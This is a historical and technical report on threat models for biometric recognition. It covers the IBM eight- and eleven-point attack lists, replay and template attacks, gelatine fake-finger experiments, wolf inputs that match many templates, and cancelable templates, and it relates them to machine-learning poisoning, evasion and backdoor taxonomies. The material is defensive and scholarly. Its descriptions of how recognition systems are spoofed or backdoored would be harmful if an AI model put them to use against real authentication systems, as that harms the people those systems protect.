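# Attack-point models of biometric systems and their place in the history of machine learning threat models

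## How a biometric system works and what a threat model describes

Biometric recognition automatically identifies people or verifies their identity from traits of the body or behaviour, such as fingerprints, faces, irises, voices and signatures. Phones use it to unlock, border posts to check travellers, and police forces to search their records. In 2001 three researchers at IBM, Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle, listed eight points at which an attacker can interfere with such a system, and engineers still use their list. Machine learning, the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules, later acquired its own attack classifications, some of which look much like the IBM list. Judging whether the likeness has a historical basis requires examining the details of both.

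### One finger, from enrolment to decision

A person first uses a biometric system at enrolment. Suppose a bank customer registers her right index finger so that a cash dispenser can recognise it later. She presses it on the sensor, the device that captures the trait. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002) describes the oldest kind of inkless scanner, in which the finger touches one side of a prism while a camera records the reflected light. The resulting image is about an inch square at 500 dots per inch.

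The image goes to the feature extractor, which turns a captured sample into the numbers used for comparison. For fingerprints, the software usually works out the ridge direction at each pixel, uses that to clean up the image, and thins the ridges to lines. It then finds the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, which fingerprint examiners call minutiae, and discards false ones caused by dirt or small cuts. The output can be as simple as a list of triples (x, y, θ), giving the coordinates and ridge direction of each minutia.

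That list becomes the customer's template, the stored digital representation of her trait, and the system saves it in the template database under her account number. The database may be on one central machine, or each customer may carry her own template on a smart card.

Some weeks later, she inserts her bank card into a cash dispenser to claim an identity and presses her finger on its sensor. The sensor and the feature extractor again produce a list of minutiae. The matcher compares this list with the template on file under her account number and outputs a similarity score. A decision module turns the score into a yes or a no and passes it to the application the system protects, in this case the cash dispenser.

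Different authors divide a biometric system into different components. Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar (2008), in *Biometric Template Security*, count the decision module as a separate component, while Bolle and colleagues include the decision in the matching stage. The number of attack points in a model depends on how many components and connections it includes.

### Why two prints of one finger never agree

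A password is either right or wrong, but two impressions of the same finger may match only in part. Jain and colleagues show two impressions of one finger taken on different days. The first has 33 minutiae and the second has 26, but only 16 appear in both.

Two prints of the same finger differ even when neither is defective. The finger lands in a slightly different place and at a different angle each time, so some of the skin that touched the sensor at enrolment misses it later. With the small chip sensors that Bolle and colleagues describe, about half an inch on a side, two impressions may hardly overlap. Skin also stretches as it presses on the surface, so shifting and rotating one image will not align it exactly with the other. Extra pressure can make a ridge ending look like a fork, so many matching programs do not distinguish between the two. Dry skin leaves a weak image on an optical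 scanner, and wet skin leaves a saturated one.

A system that required identical lists would reject its own customers nearly every time. It has to tolerate differences, and the same tolerance applies to strangers. Jain and colleagues describe a second problem caused by the variation. Standard encryption turns two slightly different inputs into wholly different outputs, so a matcher cannot compare prints in encrypted form. A system that encrypts its templates in the ordinary way must therefore decrypt one at every attempt, which exposes it. Templates draw so much attention from attackers partly for this reason, and partly because a bank cannot replace a customer's finger the way it can replace a card number.

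### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A threshold *t* sets the tolerance. The system accepts the person if the score *s* is at least *t* and rejects her otherwise.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a matcher gives scores from 0 to 100. Ten attempts by rightful customers score 45, 58, 66, 70, 73, 77, 80, 84, 88 and 91. Ten attempts by impostors score 8, 12, 15, 19, 22, 27, 31, 38, 49 and 62.

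| Threshold | Customers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 65 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A biometric system's false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts it wrongly accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts it wrongly rejects. Because impostor and genuine scores overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero. The operator has to choose a threshold, which is mostly a tradeoff between security and convenience.

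Real matchers make far fewer errors than this one, but they still have to trade false rejects against false accepts. Bolle and colleagues give false reject rates of 3 to 7 per cent for the fingerprint matchers of their day, with false accept rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In an example they borrow from the researcher Lawrence O'Gorman, 70,000 passengers pass through an airport in a day. If the system wrongly rejects 3 per cent, staff have to deal with 2,100 honest people. Some will get through on a second try. The airport could also lower the threshold to reject fewer honest passengers, but it would then let in more impostors.

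Careless enrolment can make any match threshold ineffective. Bolle and colleagues remark that almost any finger would match a template with only one minutia.

### Verification and identification

The cash dispenser performs verification. The customer claims an identity by giving her account number, and the matcher compares her sample with the one template stored under that number. In identification, the person makes no such claim. The system searches the database for templates that resemble the person's sample, and each comparison adds another chance of error.

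If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a search through *n* templates produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly *np* for small *p*. Bolle and colleagues give the example of 300 passengers boarding a jumbo jet, each compared with a watch list of 25 faces at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. Those 7,500 comparisons would put about seven innocent people under suspicion.

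A watch list also reverses the consequences of the two errors, so that a false match is a nuisance and a missed match is a security failure. The attacker's goal changes too. A thief at a cash dispenser wants to match somebody else, while a fugitive at a border wants to match nobody. Serratosa (2020), in *Security in biometric systems*, mentions four people whom police arrested in June 2009 as they tried to enter Japan with surgically altered fingerprints. Like the thief, they targeted a fingerprint sensor, but they wanted to avoid a match.

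### What a threat model describes

The false accept rate measures how often a system accepts impostors who present their own finger without trying to imitate anyone else's. It does not count attackers who cast a customer's fingerprint in gelatine or send a recorded image down the cable behind the sensor. A designer needs a threat model to reason about these attackers, which is an explicit description of where an attacker can act and what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

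An attack point is a component of the system, or a channel between two components, where an attacker can interfere. All the attack points together make up the attack surface, which is what the IBM list describes. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) uses the list this way and adds three headings for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

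Those headings come from work on the security of machine learning. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) assumes an attacker who pursues a goal rationally, limited by what they know about the classifier and how far they can manipulate data. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied this scheme to biometrics in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, and their co-author Paolo Russu describes it at length in a doctoral thesis.

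The attacker's goals there fall into three categories: passing as another person (a breach of integrity), keeping legitimate users out (availability), and extracting private information such as a template (privacy). The attacker may target a particular user or anyone.

Hafemann and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge as some part of the set (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the way the system represents samples as features, f the training algorithm and w the values learned in training. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. One with limited knowledge uses substitutes, for instance by collecting similar data and training a stand-in for the real system.

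Capability is what the attacker can alter: the object in front of the sensor, the signal on a cable, an entry in the database, or the examples the system learns from.

Russu combines the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in one expression. The attacker looks in a set *A* of possible actions for the action *a* that maximizes *g*(*a*; θ). The function *g* measures how well an action serves the goal, θ stands for what the attacker knows, and capability determines what is in *A*. The location of the attack enters the expression only as part of capability. A list of attack points therefore helps define *A* but doesn't specify *g* or θ, which are also needed to predict what the attacker will do.

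In one of Russu's examples, an attacker who has a single print that the victim left on some surface can only copy it as faithfully as possible. A second attacker, who has several prints and knows how the matcher computes its score, can design the fake to suit the matcher. Both present a false finger to the same sensor, but the second is more dangerous. Specialists in signature verification have long graded forgers in this way. Bolle and colleagues describe a scale that runs from someone who scribbles anything, through someone who has practised at home from a paper copy and someone who has watched the victim sign, up to the professional. They add that researchers on other biometrics had hardly begun to grade attackers by skill.

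The template database is a single attack point that intruders can target for different purposes. Serratosa describes an intruder who overwrites a customer's template with his own to pass as her, one who adds an unauthorized person, and one who tampers with records to shut somebody out.

Russu complains that several earlier studies of biometric weaknesses never made clear what the attacker would have to know. The complaint is fair, because a reader of such a study cannot tell an attack that takes no special knowledge from one that requires the manufacturer's source code. Still, a list that gives only the places where a system can be attacked is useful, because defences also apply at particular places. Someone deciding which connections to encrypt, or whether to buy a sensor that can detect fake fingers, first needs to know where the system is exposed.

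*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) provides a concrete example of a threat model for a face recognition system that updates its stored templates as people use it. The attacker wants to change the victim's template until the system accepts the attacker's own face, with as few visits and rejected samples as possible. The attacker has at least one photograph of the victim but no access during enrolment. The study first assumes that the attacker has full access to the trained network that extracts the features, then tests a weaker attacker without that access.

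### Training, use and the question of stage

For machine learning, it also matters a great deal when an attack takes place. During training, an algorithm receives examples, often with the right answers attached, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on them. During deployment, the trained model gives answers about new data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) assigns poisoning, which corrupts what a system learns from, to the training stage. It assigns evasion, which alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, to the deployment stage. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen input later triggers, and the usual kind requires control over both the training data and the inputs during deployment.

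Classifying attacks by the stage they target can separate attacks that a list of attack points would group together. For example, holding a doctored photograph up to a camera is evasion if the attacker wants to get through the door that day, but it is poisoning if the system updates its templates with the samples it accepts and the attacker wants to shift a template. NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

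Enrolment and verification correspond only loosely to training and use in machine learning. When the bank customer enrols, the system stores a list of minutiae without training a model. In the signature system of Hafemann and colleagues, however, enrolment includes training a separate classifier for each user. One of the feature extractors they test is also trained before enrolment. An attacker could interfere with either training phase.

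Anyone who diagrams a recognition system will draw roughly the same picture, with an input, some features, a comparison and an output, and anyone who then asks how it might fail will start numbering the parts and the connections between them. Two people can therefore produce similar diagrams without having seen each other's work. A citation, a credited diagram or a reused numbering is stronger evidence of influence. Jain and colleagues credit their diagram of attack points to the IBM researchers, and Hafemann and colleagues cite the list by name, but both groups were writing about biometrics. Their citations leave open whether the biometric list helped shape the general taxonomies of attacks on machine learning or whether those taxonomies only resemble it.

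## The IBM list of attack points, 1999 to 2002

Ratha, Connell and Bolle drew up their list with unattended machines in mind. A guard at an airport gate may notice a passenger's rubber fingertip, but a shop that checks fingerprints over the internet receives only data from a scanner on a customer's desk and cannot see what produced it. Bolle and colleagues observe that a remote attacker may have time for many attempts before anyone notices, and may be able to tamper with the equipment. They add that supervised sites are still vulnerable to the replay of a recorded signal.

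### What prompted the list

The case for using biometrics online rested on the faults of passwords. In *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*, Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) point out that someone can learn a password by looking over a user's shoulder, and that an employee can lend one to a colleague. Nobody can then prove who carried out a transaction. A fingerprint ties the transaction to a person's body, but checking it requires a sensor, a feature extractor, a matcher and the connections between them, and an attacker can interfere with each of these.

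The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had described part of this problem two years earlier in *Biometrics*, a column for *Communications of the ACM* (Schneier, 1999). He imagines a service that recognises customers from Polaroid photographs sent by post. Making your face look like Alice's is hard, but taking a picture of her is easy, and the service cannot tell when or where the picture was taken. A fingerprint reader on a keyboard has the same weakness if a computer elsewhere does the checking, because an attacker can inject a digital copy of Alice's thumbprint into the communications between them.

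Schneier concludes that the verifier must establish both that the sample came from the person at the time of verification and that it matches the one on file. A matcher checks only the second. He also complains that "once someone steals your biometric, it remains stolen for life", and that a person who uses one thumb to start a car, open medical records and read email has in effect used one password for all three. He still thinks biometrics are useful where the connection from reader to verifier is secure, for instance to unlock a key stored on a card.

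The IBM researchers knew Schneier's column, which is one of only six references in Ratha, Connell and Bolle's *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (2001). The citation doesn't prove that the column gave them the idea, since three of the other five references are to their own earlier work. Ratha and Bolle had written a book chapter on authentication with smartcards in 1999. In October of that year all three published "A biometrics-based secure authentication system" at the AutoID conference, and in November 2000 they published a method for hiding data in compressed fingerprint images. They were working on the security of the whole system at about the time the column appeared.

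The AutoID paper may already have contained a form of the list, given its subject and authors, but this is unconfirmed. The earliest confirmed date for the list is 2001.

### The eight points of 2001

Three publications in 2001 dealt with the weak points. IBM issued the report on secure user authentication on 2 March. Ratha and colleagues presented the minutiae paper, which included a calculation of how hard it would be to guess a matching set of minutiae, at a conference in early June. Later writers tend to credit the 21-page version in the *IBM Systems Journal*, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*. Veridium, a company that sells biometric authentication, names it as the origin of the classification.

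The eight attack points come from a block diagram of a biometric system. Four are components (sensor, feature extractor, matcher and template database) and four are connections (sensor to extractor, extractor to matcher, database to matcher, and matcher to the protected application). A 2021 slide from Mustansiriyah University in Baghdad has the same diagram and numbering.

Several of the examples below come from *Security analysis of smartcard to card reader communications for biometric cardholder authentication* (Rila and Mitchell, 2002). Rila and Mitchell, of Royal Holloway, University of London, asked what a thief could do with a stolen smartcard that holds its owner's fingerprint template, if the thief could intercept or alter the messages between card and reader. The thief might do this by slipping a device into the reader's slot or planting a bug in the reader.

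1. A fake trait at the sensor. The attacker needs access to the sensor and a good enough imitation, such as a photograph, a rubber mask or a video. Bolle and colleagues also include coercion here, as when a robber forces a customer at gunpoint to use a cash dispenser. In that case the finger is real and alive, so a test for fake fingers is no help.

2. A recorded signal replayed after the sensor. The attacker must control the connection between the sensor and the feature extractor, and must have a digital copy of the victim's trait. Schneier's injected thumbprint belongs here. In one of Rila and Mitchell's arrangements the sensor is on the card and sends its image to the reader, so a thief can put the owner's image in place of his own. He might lift the owner's print from some object and convert it into the format that the sensor produces.

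3. An overridden feature extractor. The attacker must be able to alter the extractor's software, for instance by installing a Trojan horse, a program with a concealed harmful function. Bolle and colleagues describe one that outputs a preselected set of features at a given time or under a specific condition. The hidden condition resembles the trigger of a backdoor in machine learning, though here the attacker tampers with a program and no training is involved.

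4. Substituted features. The attacker must control the connection between extractor and matcher and know how the system represents features. The danger is greatest when the two components are far apart, as when a reader sends minutiae to a smartcard that does the matching. Rila and Mitchell rate the risk as high if the thief has also recorded the owner's features from an earlier session with the same card. Otherwise he has to derive them from a print, and they call the risk medium.

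5. An overridden matcher. The attacker must be able to alter the matching software so that it gives the score he wants. A false high score lets an impostor in, and a false low score locks a customer out. For example, the altered matcher might work normally for every account except one.

6. Altered templates. The attacker must be able to write to the template database, or to the smartcard if each customer carries her own template. Besides replacing a customer's template, he could delete a known terrorist from a watch list. He would then need no disguise at the border.

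7. An altered template channel. The attacker must control the connection that carries templates from the database to the matcher. Rila and Mitchell's thief waits for the stolen card to send its owner's template to the reader, replaces it with his own, and presents his own finger. He can get a template in the right format by monitoring what his own card sends. The stored template never changes, so checking the stored records would not reveal the attack.

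8. An overridden decision. The attacker must control the matcher's output on its way to the application. Where the reader does the matching and reports the result to the card, the thief changes "reject" to "accept". Rila and Mitchell call this trivially easy for anyone who can alter the traffic, and rate the risk as very high.

The attack points differ in how much the attacker must know about the victim. At points 1, 2 and 4 he generally needs a usable copy of the victim's trait, while at point 7 he can use his own template. At point 8, the last connection, he needs no biometric data at all, so a more accurate matcher will not stop him.

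A particular system may not expose all eight points. Rila and Mitchell compare five ways of dividing the work between card and reader, all with the template stored on the card. They assume that nobody can tamper with the card, and they do not consider fake fingers. They use their own labels for the threats, so the last column of this table gives the corresponding IBM numbers.

| Other parts on the card | Parts in the reader | What crosses the link | Points exposed on the link |
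|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sensor, extractor, matcher | Template, decision | 7, 8 |
| Sensor | Extractor, matcher | Image, template, decision | 2, 7, 8 |
| Matcher | Sensor, extractor | Features | 4 |
| Sensor, matcher | Extractor | Image, features | 2, 4 |
| Sensor, extractor, matcher | None | Nothing used to check the finger | None |

Moving the matcher onto the card means the template and the decision no longer travel over the link, and moving everything onto the card leaves an eavesdropper nothing to intercept during the check. A designer could not learn this from the list alone. Rila and Mitchell describe an earlier analysis of weaknesses in biometric systems as "rather general in nature" because it assumed no particular architecture. Whether or not they meant the IBM list, it has the same limitation, but its generality let engineers apply it to faces and voices as well as fingerprints.

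### Eleven points in 2002

Bolle, Connell and Ratha returned to the subject in *Biometric perils and patches* (2002), published in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. In June 2002 they also finished *Biometrics 101* with their IBM colleagues Sharathchandra Pankanti and Andrew Senior. This is the long introduction to the field already cited for its account of fingerprint matching, and they wrote it partly to help IBM's consultants and customers choose biometric products. In the preface they suggest that computer security specialists may have regarded biometrics as outside their field because a biometric system can only give a probable answer, and they hope specialists in the two fields will talk more.

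Their chapter on points of attack treats a biometric system as a kind of pattern recognition system. Such a system acquires a signal (stage A), turns it into a representation (B) and compares that with stored representations (C) for an application (D). The chapter adds enrolment (E) and the database (F), and lists eleven points of attack. The first five match those of 2001, but the numbering differs after that.

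| Place of attack | 2001 number | 2002 number |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Connection from sensor to feature extractor | 2 | 2 |
| Feature extractor | 3 | 3 |
| Connection from extractor to matcher | 4 | 4 |
| Matcher | 5 | 5 |
| Template database | 6 | 10 |
| Connection from database to matcher | 7 | 7 |
| Decision on its way to the application | 8 | 6 |
| Enrolment | none | 8 |
| Connection from enrolment to database (probably) | none | 9 |
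| Protected application | none | 11 |

The meaning of "attack point 6" or "attack point 8" therefore depends on which version of the list a writer is using. From here on, this report uses the 2001 numbering unless a sentence gives the year 2002.

The table says "probably" because the chapter is inconsistent about point 9 of 2002. It describes point 9 as a place where an attacker can override the representation sent from the database to the matcher, but it has already described that attack at point 7. The most likely explanation is a slip. The diagram has six components and five connections, which make eleven points only if point 9 is the connection from enrolment to the database. Its number also falls between those of enrolment (8) and the database (10).

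Enrolment was the most important addition. It has its own sensor and feature extractor, and Bolle and colleagues consider it vulnerable at points 1 to 6 of the 2002 list. An attacker who enrols under a false identity does not need to deceive the system again, because it will keep matching him correctly to that identity. Their example is a hacker who works with the supervisor of an enrolment centre to register an invented or stolen identity. They recommend tighter security at enrolment than at later checks, with trusted and competent staff in charge.

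They added the protected application because a thief who can break into a bank's payment software does not need to get past its fingerprint check. A biometric system therefore still needs the ordinary security services that protect a password system.

The chapter also covers abuses that are hard to assign to a single component or connection. Some operators have the authority to overrule the system for cases such as a customer with no fingers, and a dishonest operator can use it to admit an accomplice. An intruder can walk through a door behind a legitimate user. The chapter mentions only briefly hill climbing, in which the attacker improves a fake input step by step until the matcher accepts it.

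A list of locations also leaves out the choice of victim. Bolle and colleagues describe Doddington's zoo, a classification in which most users are sheep, whom the system handles well, goats are people it often rejects by mistake, lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. An impostor who picks a lamb is more likely to be accepted than the system's average false accept rate implies, even though he attacks at the same sensor as other impostors.

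### What the authors considered dangerous

Bolle and colleagues thought the greatest threat among the eleven points was a fake or previously recorded trait, presented either physically at the sensor (point 1) or electronically just behind it (point 2). They were especially worried about this at enrolment. They expected electronic impersonation to become feasible if it was not already, and wrote that researchers had not yet paid enough attention to detecting fake traits. They gave no count of real attacks to support this ranking, so it is best read as expert judgement.

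The IBM researchers worried less about stored templates, and thought traditional technology could secure them, whether in a central database or on smartcards. This looks optimistic given the problem that Jain and colleagues described six years later, that each comparison exposes an encrypted template. The IBM researchers themselves warned that a thief would have plenty of time to tamper with a smartcard. They treated privacy as a separate, unsolved problem. They wanted to compare templates in a scrambled form from which nobody could recover the original identity, and described their own work on this as a first attempt. They therefore seem to have been confident about keeping intruders out of the database, but not about what operators or thieves might do with the templates inside it.

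The chapter also mentions training data, but only as something that affects accuracy. A matcher has to estimate the probability that two samples come from the same person. Bolle and colleagues write that several things limit the precision of this estimate, including the quality of the sample and "the quality of the training data that is used to optimize the matching process". They do not show the data in their diagram or include it as a point of attack on either list. An attacker who corrupted it could shift the matcher's scores without changing the matcher's program. The nearest entry, the Trojan horse at point 5, describes a different kind of interference.

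### Countermeasures at the sensor and behind it

The IBM researchers' countermeasures follow their ranking fairly closely. Against replay at point 2, they proposed making each transaction different, so that a recording of an earlier one would fail. This is called challenge and response, in which the verifier sends an unpredictable question that only a genuine, present party can answer.

The most familiar form of challenge-response is in speaker recognition. The system asks the caller to say a phrase it has just chosen, so a recording of another phrase is useless. Bolle and colleagues note that this costs more and bothers the user more, and that speech programs that learn to imitate a voice would provide tools for defeating it. For fingerprints, they mention systems that use video of the finger instead of a single image.

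They also proposed sending the challenge to the sensor, which requires no extra effort from the user. Suppose the bank's server sends the sensor a challenge to calculate a value from the brightness of the 12th, 407th and 9,310th pixels of the next image it captures. The sensor captures the image, calculates the answer and sends both to the server, which checks the answer against the image. An attacker who injects an old image must also supply an answer to the new challenge.

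If the calculation were public, however, an attacker could perform it on the old image. The answer therefore has to depend on something inside the sensor that the attacker lacks, such as a secret key. This requires a secure processor in the sensor, and Bolle and colleagues thought many silicon fingerprint scanners could easily accommodate one. This does not stop attacks at point 1, because a genuine sensor will give a correct answer for an image of a gelatine finger.

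Hiding data in the image is another defence against replay. The server can send the customer's computer a new string of bits for each transaction. The computer encodes the string in the compressed fingerprint image through changes too small to disturb the minutiae, then sends the image back. The server extracts the string and rejects the image if the string is missing or out of date, as it would be in an image stolen from an earlier transaction. This method also needs a secret, since an attacker who knew exactly how to embed a string could write the current one into a stolen image. He could do the same if he controlled the computer that embeds it.

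Bolle and colleagues expected attackers to defeat all of these defences eventually, even challenge-and-response systems. But they thought that making impersonation harder would at least deter casual attackers, who they believed were the majority.

At point 1 they had less to offer. Some fingerprint scanners of the time could automatically reject dead or fake fingers, and the authors expected such tests to improve as computing power became cheaper. They also suggested asking for more than one biometric, which gives an impostor more to copy. If a system accepts a person only when both a finger and a face match, and errors on the two are independent, its false accept rate is the product of the two separate rates:

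FA = FAₐ × FA_b

Two matchers that each accept one impostor in 1,000 would together accept one in a million. The price is a higher false reject rate, because a customer now has two chances to fail:

FR = FRₐ + FR_b − FRₐ × FR_b

If each matcher wrongly rejects 3 per cent of customers, the combination rejects 5.91 per cent. The one-in-a-million figure applies only to strangers who get through by chance. An attacker who has photographed the victim and lifted her fingerprint from a glass is prepared for both tests, so his results on them are not independent. An attacker who can override the decision at point 8 bypasses both matchers.

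### Templates that can be revoked

The IBM researchers' most original proposal was cancelable biometrics, which addresses Schneier's complaint that a stolen biometric remains compromised. The system stores a deliberately distorted version of the trait. If that version is stolen, the operator deletes it and enrols the customer again with a different distortion. Bolle, Connell and Ratha set out the method in a patent, *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*. Like Schneier, they begin by comparing biometrics with credentials that can be replaced. A customer whose fingerprint is compromised has only nine other fingers to use, and one whose face is compromised has no substitute.

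At enrolment, the system chooses a distortion for the customer, applies it to her sample and stores only the result. At each later visit it applies the same distortion to the new sample and compares the two distorted versions. It can distort the raw signal, for example by warping a face image or scrambling the frequencies of a voice, or it can distort the features extracted from the signal.

The distortion has to be repeatable. Unlike ordinary encryption, it must turn two slightly different prints of one finger into two slightly different outputs. The distorted version also keeps the format of the original, so a matcher can compare distorted sets of minutiae in the usual way. Repeatability is difficult with fingerprints because, if the distortion moves each minutia by an amount that depends on its position, a finger placed slightly to the left would be distorted differently. The system described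 in the patent therefore first aligns each print to a standard position.

For privacy, the distortion should also be impossible to reverse. One version in the patent applies a many-to-one function to a coordinate of each minutia. If the function maps three values of *x* to each distorted value, a thief who has the distorted template and knows the function still faces three possibilities for every minutia. A print with 33 minutiae would have 3³³ combinations, or about 5.6 quadrillion. The real protection would be weaker, because many of those combinations would not look like a human fingerprint and the thief could discard them. Merging different positions also discards information that helps the matcher tell people apart.

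In the patent, Bolle and colleagues distinguish this distortion from two older techniques. Compression also transforms a biometric signal in a repeatable way, but it gives no protection because the methods are public and the decompressed signal is very close to the original. An earlier patent by other inventors proposed encrypting a person's biometrics on a portable card, but the server still has access to the true biometric during the comparison and could check it against other databases. If each installation used a different distortion, a bank and an employer could enrol the same finger but be unable to match their records.

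Cancelable biometrics thus limits the damage when someone copies a template from the database. Point 6, as first described, concerned altered templates and did not quite cover this kind of theft. Cancelable biometrics offers much less protection against a fake finger. A thief who has made a gelatine copy of a customer's finger from a print on a glass can press it on the sensor. The system will apply her current distortion to the copy just as it would to her real finger, so cancelling her template and issuing a new one does not stop him.

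## Experiments that tested the attack points, 1998 to 2007

The IBM researchers ranked their attack points by judgement. Around the same time, others began to measure how hard some of the attacks were. They concentrated on fake traits presented to the sensor (point 1), artificial images and feature sets injected after the sensor (points 2 and 4), and what a thief can do with a template (point 6). Attacks on the matcher or its output (points 5 and 8) work regardless of the biometric, so experiments there would have taught them less.

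### Fake fingers

In 1998 the trade magazine *Network Computing* tested six fingerprint devices and fooled four of them. Two years later Ton van der Putte and Jeroen Keuning tested another six sensors with dummy fingers made from cheap, easily bought materials. Uludag (2006) reports in *Secure Biometric Systems* that five sensors accepted a dummy at the first attempt and the sixth accepted one at the second.

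Some manufacturers claimed that their sensors could recognise living skin by its temperature, conductivity, heartbeat or electrical properties. Van der Putte and Keuning doubted that this would help much. Such tests have the same tolerance problem as fingerprint matching. A sensor has to accept its owner in both summer heat and winter cold, so the manufacturer must set wide limits, and a very thin dummy may stay within them.

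In the best-known experiment, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues at Yokohama National University attacked 11 fingerprint systems with gelatine fingers. All 11 systems enrolled copies made with the help of the finger's owner and accepted them at later checks 68 to 100 per cent of the time. All 11 also enrolled copies made without the owner's help and accepted them more than 67 per cent of the time. By comparison, strangers using their own fingers got past the matchers of the day at most about once in 1,000 attempts.

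The IBM researchers had been especially worried about fakes at enrolment, and the enrolment results supported that concern. If a system enrols a gelatine finger, an attacker can register one under an invented name and give copies to friends.

Matsumoto (2002) presented the work under the heading "Adversarial Analysis" and argued that anyone assessing a biometric system should test its resistance to fraud as well as its accuracy. The German computer magazine *c't* made a similar complaint that year, when its testers got past face, iris and fingerprint products with pictures, video and the traces earlier users had left on a sensor. According to an eWeek article, apparently the English text of the *c't* report, most published studies of biometric security had measured only false accepts and false rejects.

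Manufacturers doubted that the gelatine fingers mattered much in practice. Schneier had publicised the result in his newsletter, stressing that the fingers could be made in a home kitchen with about ten dollars' worth of ingredients. In a news item reposted by the mailing list Information Security News, Vance Bjorn of the fingerprint company Digital Persona replied that Matsumoto had documented "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment", and that manufacturers had plenty of countermeasures available. Bjorn was right about the setting, since the experiments showed what a patient person could do with an unwatched sensor but did not measure how many thieves would try. But the success rates were high on all 11 systems, so the countermeasures were either missing or ineffective in the products people could buy.

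Early attempts to use software to detect fake fingers had mixed results. Uludag describes one by Derakhshani and colleagues, who looked for the regular spacing of sweat pores along the ridges and for the spread of moisture over five seconds. They tested 18 sets each of live, dead and dummy fingers. The spacing test had an error rate of about 10 per cent, and the moisture test 11 to 39 per cent. Chen and Jain measured how the skin deforms as it presses on the sensor, since gelatine stretches differently, and detected 82 per cent of fakes in a trial with 32 fakes. Samples this small are weak evidence of how these methods would perform on fakes made from other materials.

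Uludag notes that the sensor attack requires no knowledge of the matcher or the template format, and that encryption and digital signatures cannot prevent it because it happens before any data exist. Attacks further inside the system require more technical access, and their difficulty is easier to calculate.

### Guessing a fingerprint

A security engineer can estimate the strength of a password by counting the possible passwords. In 2001, Ratha and colleagues worked out a comparable estimate for fingerprints. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the victim and sends the matcher lists of random minutiae (ridge endings and forks). The matcher accepts a list if at least *m* of its minutiae agree with the template in both position and direction.

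They took an image 300 pixels square and allowed 15 pixels for a ridge and the valley beside it. That leaves a grid of 20 by 20, or *K* = 400 places where a minutia can be. Each minutia can point in one of *d* = 4 directions. The template and the guess both contain *N* minutiae, for example 40. The chance that one guessed minutia agrees with some minutia in the template is then about

p = N / ((K − N + 1) × d)

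The term K − N + 1 favours the attacker. Since he never puts two minutiae in the same place, each miss leaves fewer places to try and slightly improves the odds for the next. The formula gives every guess the odds of the last and luckiest one. The chance that at least *m* of the *N* guesses agree is

P = Σ C(N, t) × pᵗ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = m to t = N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* minutiae out of *N*.

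With these numbers *p* is 40/1,444, or about 1 in 36, so a random guess gets about one minutia right out of 40. A matcher that demands 25 is asking for a miracle. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, give the result for *m* = 25 as about 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in a million billion billion. (The formula as they print it, with the values they list, comes to about 2⁻⁹⁵. The difference is large, but guessing is hopeless at either figure.)

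Une and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the attacker sends only 40 minutiae. The matching rule sets no such limit, so he can send 400, one in every possible place. Every minutia in the template then matches one of his in position, and the directions agree with probability 1/4. On average, 10 of the template's 40 minutiae match in both position and direction. The chance that 25 or more do so is about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million, which is 2⁵⁹ times the earlier estimate. If the matcher requires only 10 agreeing minutiae, a single such input succeeds more than half the time.

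They call such an input a wolf, extending the term from the skilled imitators of Doddington's zoo to any input, human or artificial, that matches several people's templates. The wolf attack probability is the success rate of the best such input against the average template:

- The false accept rate averages over human samples and over templates.
- The wolf attack probability averages over templates but takes the maximum over all possible inputs, including ones no human finger could produce.

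The wolf attack probability can be far higher than the false accept rate and is never lower, because a maximum over a larger set can't be lower than an average over a smaller one. The attacker in this model has no sample from the victim but knows the matching algorithm completely.

Ratha and colleagues wrote that a system could easily detect and reject an input with an excessive number of minutiae, but this is true only if the system includes such a check. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the 2001 figure assumes the check without saying so, while the 2007 figure describes the matcher alone. Une and colleagues also recalculated the original case of 40 random minutiae exactly and got about 2⁻¹¹¹. That makes random guessing with 40 minutiae even harder than the IBM researchers had thought, so the weakness in their estimate was the kind of attacker they assumed.

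Their other example is a published method for matching finger veins, which labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous. The method counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background, then divides the total by the number of vein pixels in both images. An input in which every pixel is ambiguous therefore has a mismatch ratio of zero against every template and passes at any threshold. Une and colleagues reported that they had found this universal wolf only for the matching algorithm, and had not found one for the whole system including its feature extractor. An attacker who could inject features at point 4 could use it directly, but one at the sensor would first have to find an object that produces such an image.

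### The false accept rate as a shortcut

Both calculations treat the template's minutiae as randomly scattered. Real minutiae follow the flow of the ridges, so prints from two different people are more alike than two random patterns of points. Bolle and colleagues pointed this out in 2002 and concluded that theoretical estimates of how distinctive a biometric is, including their own team's, tend to be too optimistic and are best ignored in favour of error rates measured on real samples.

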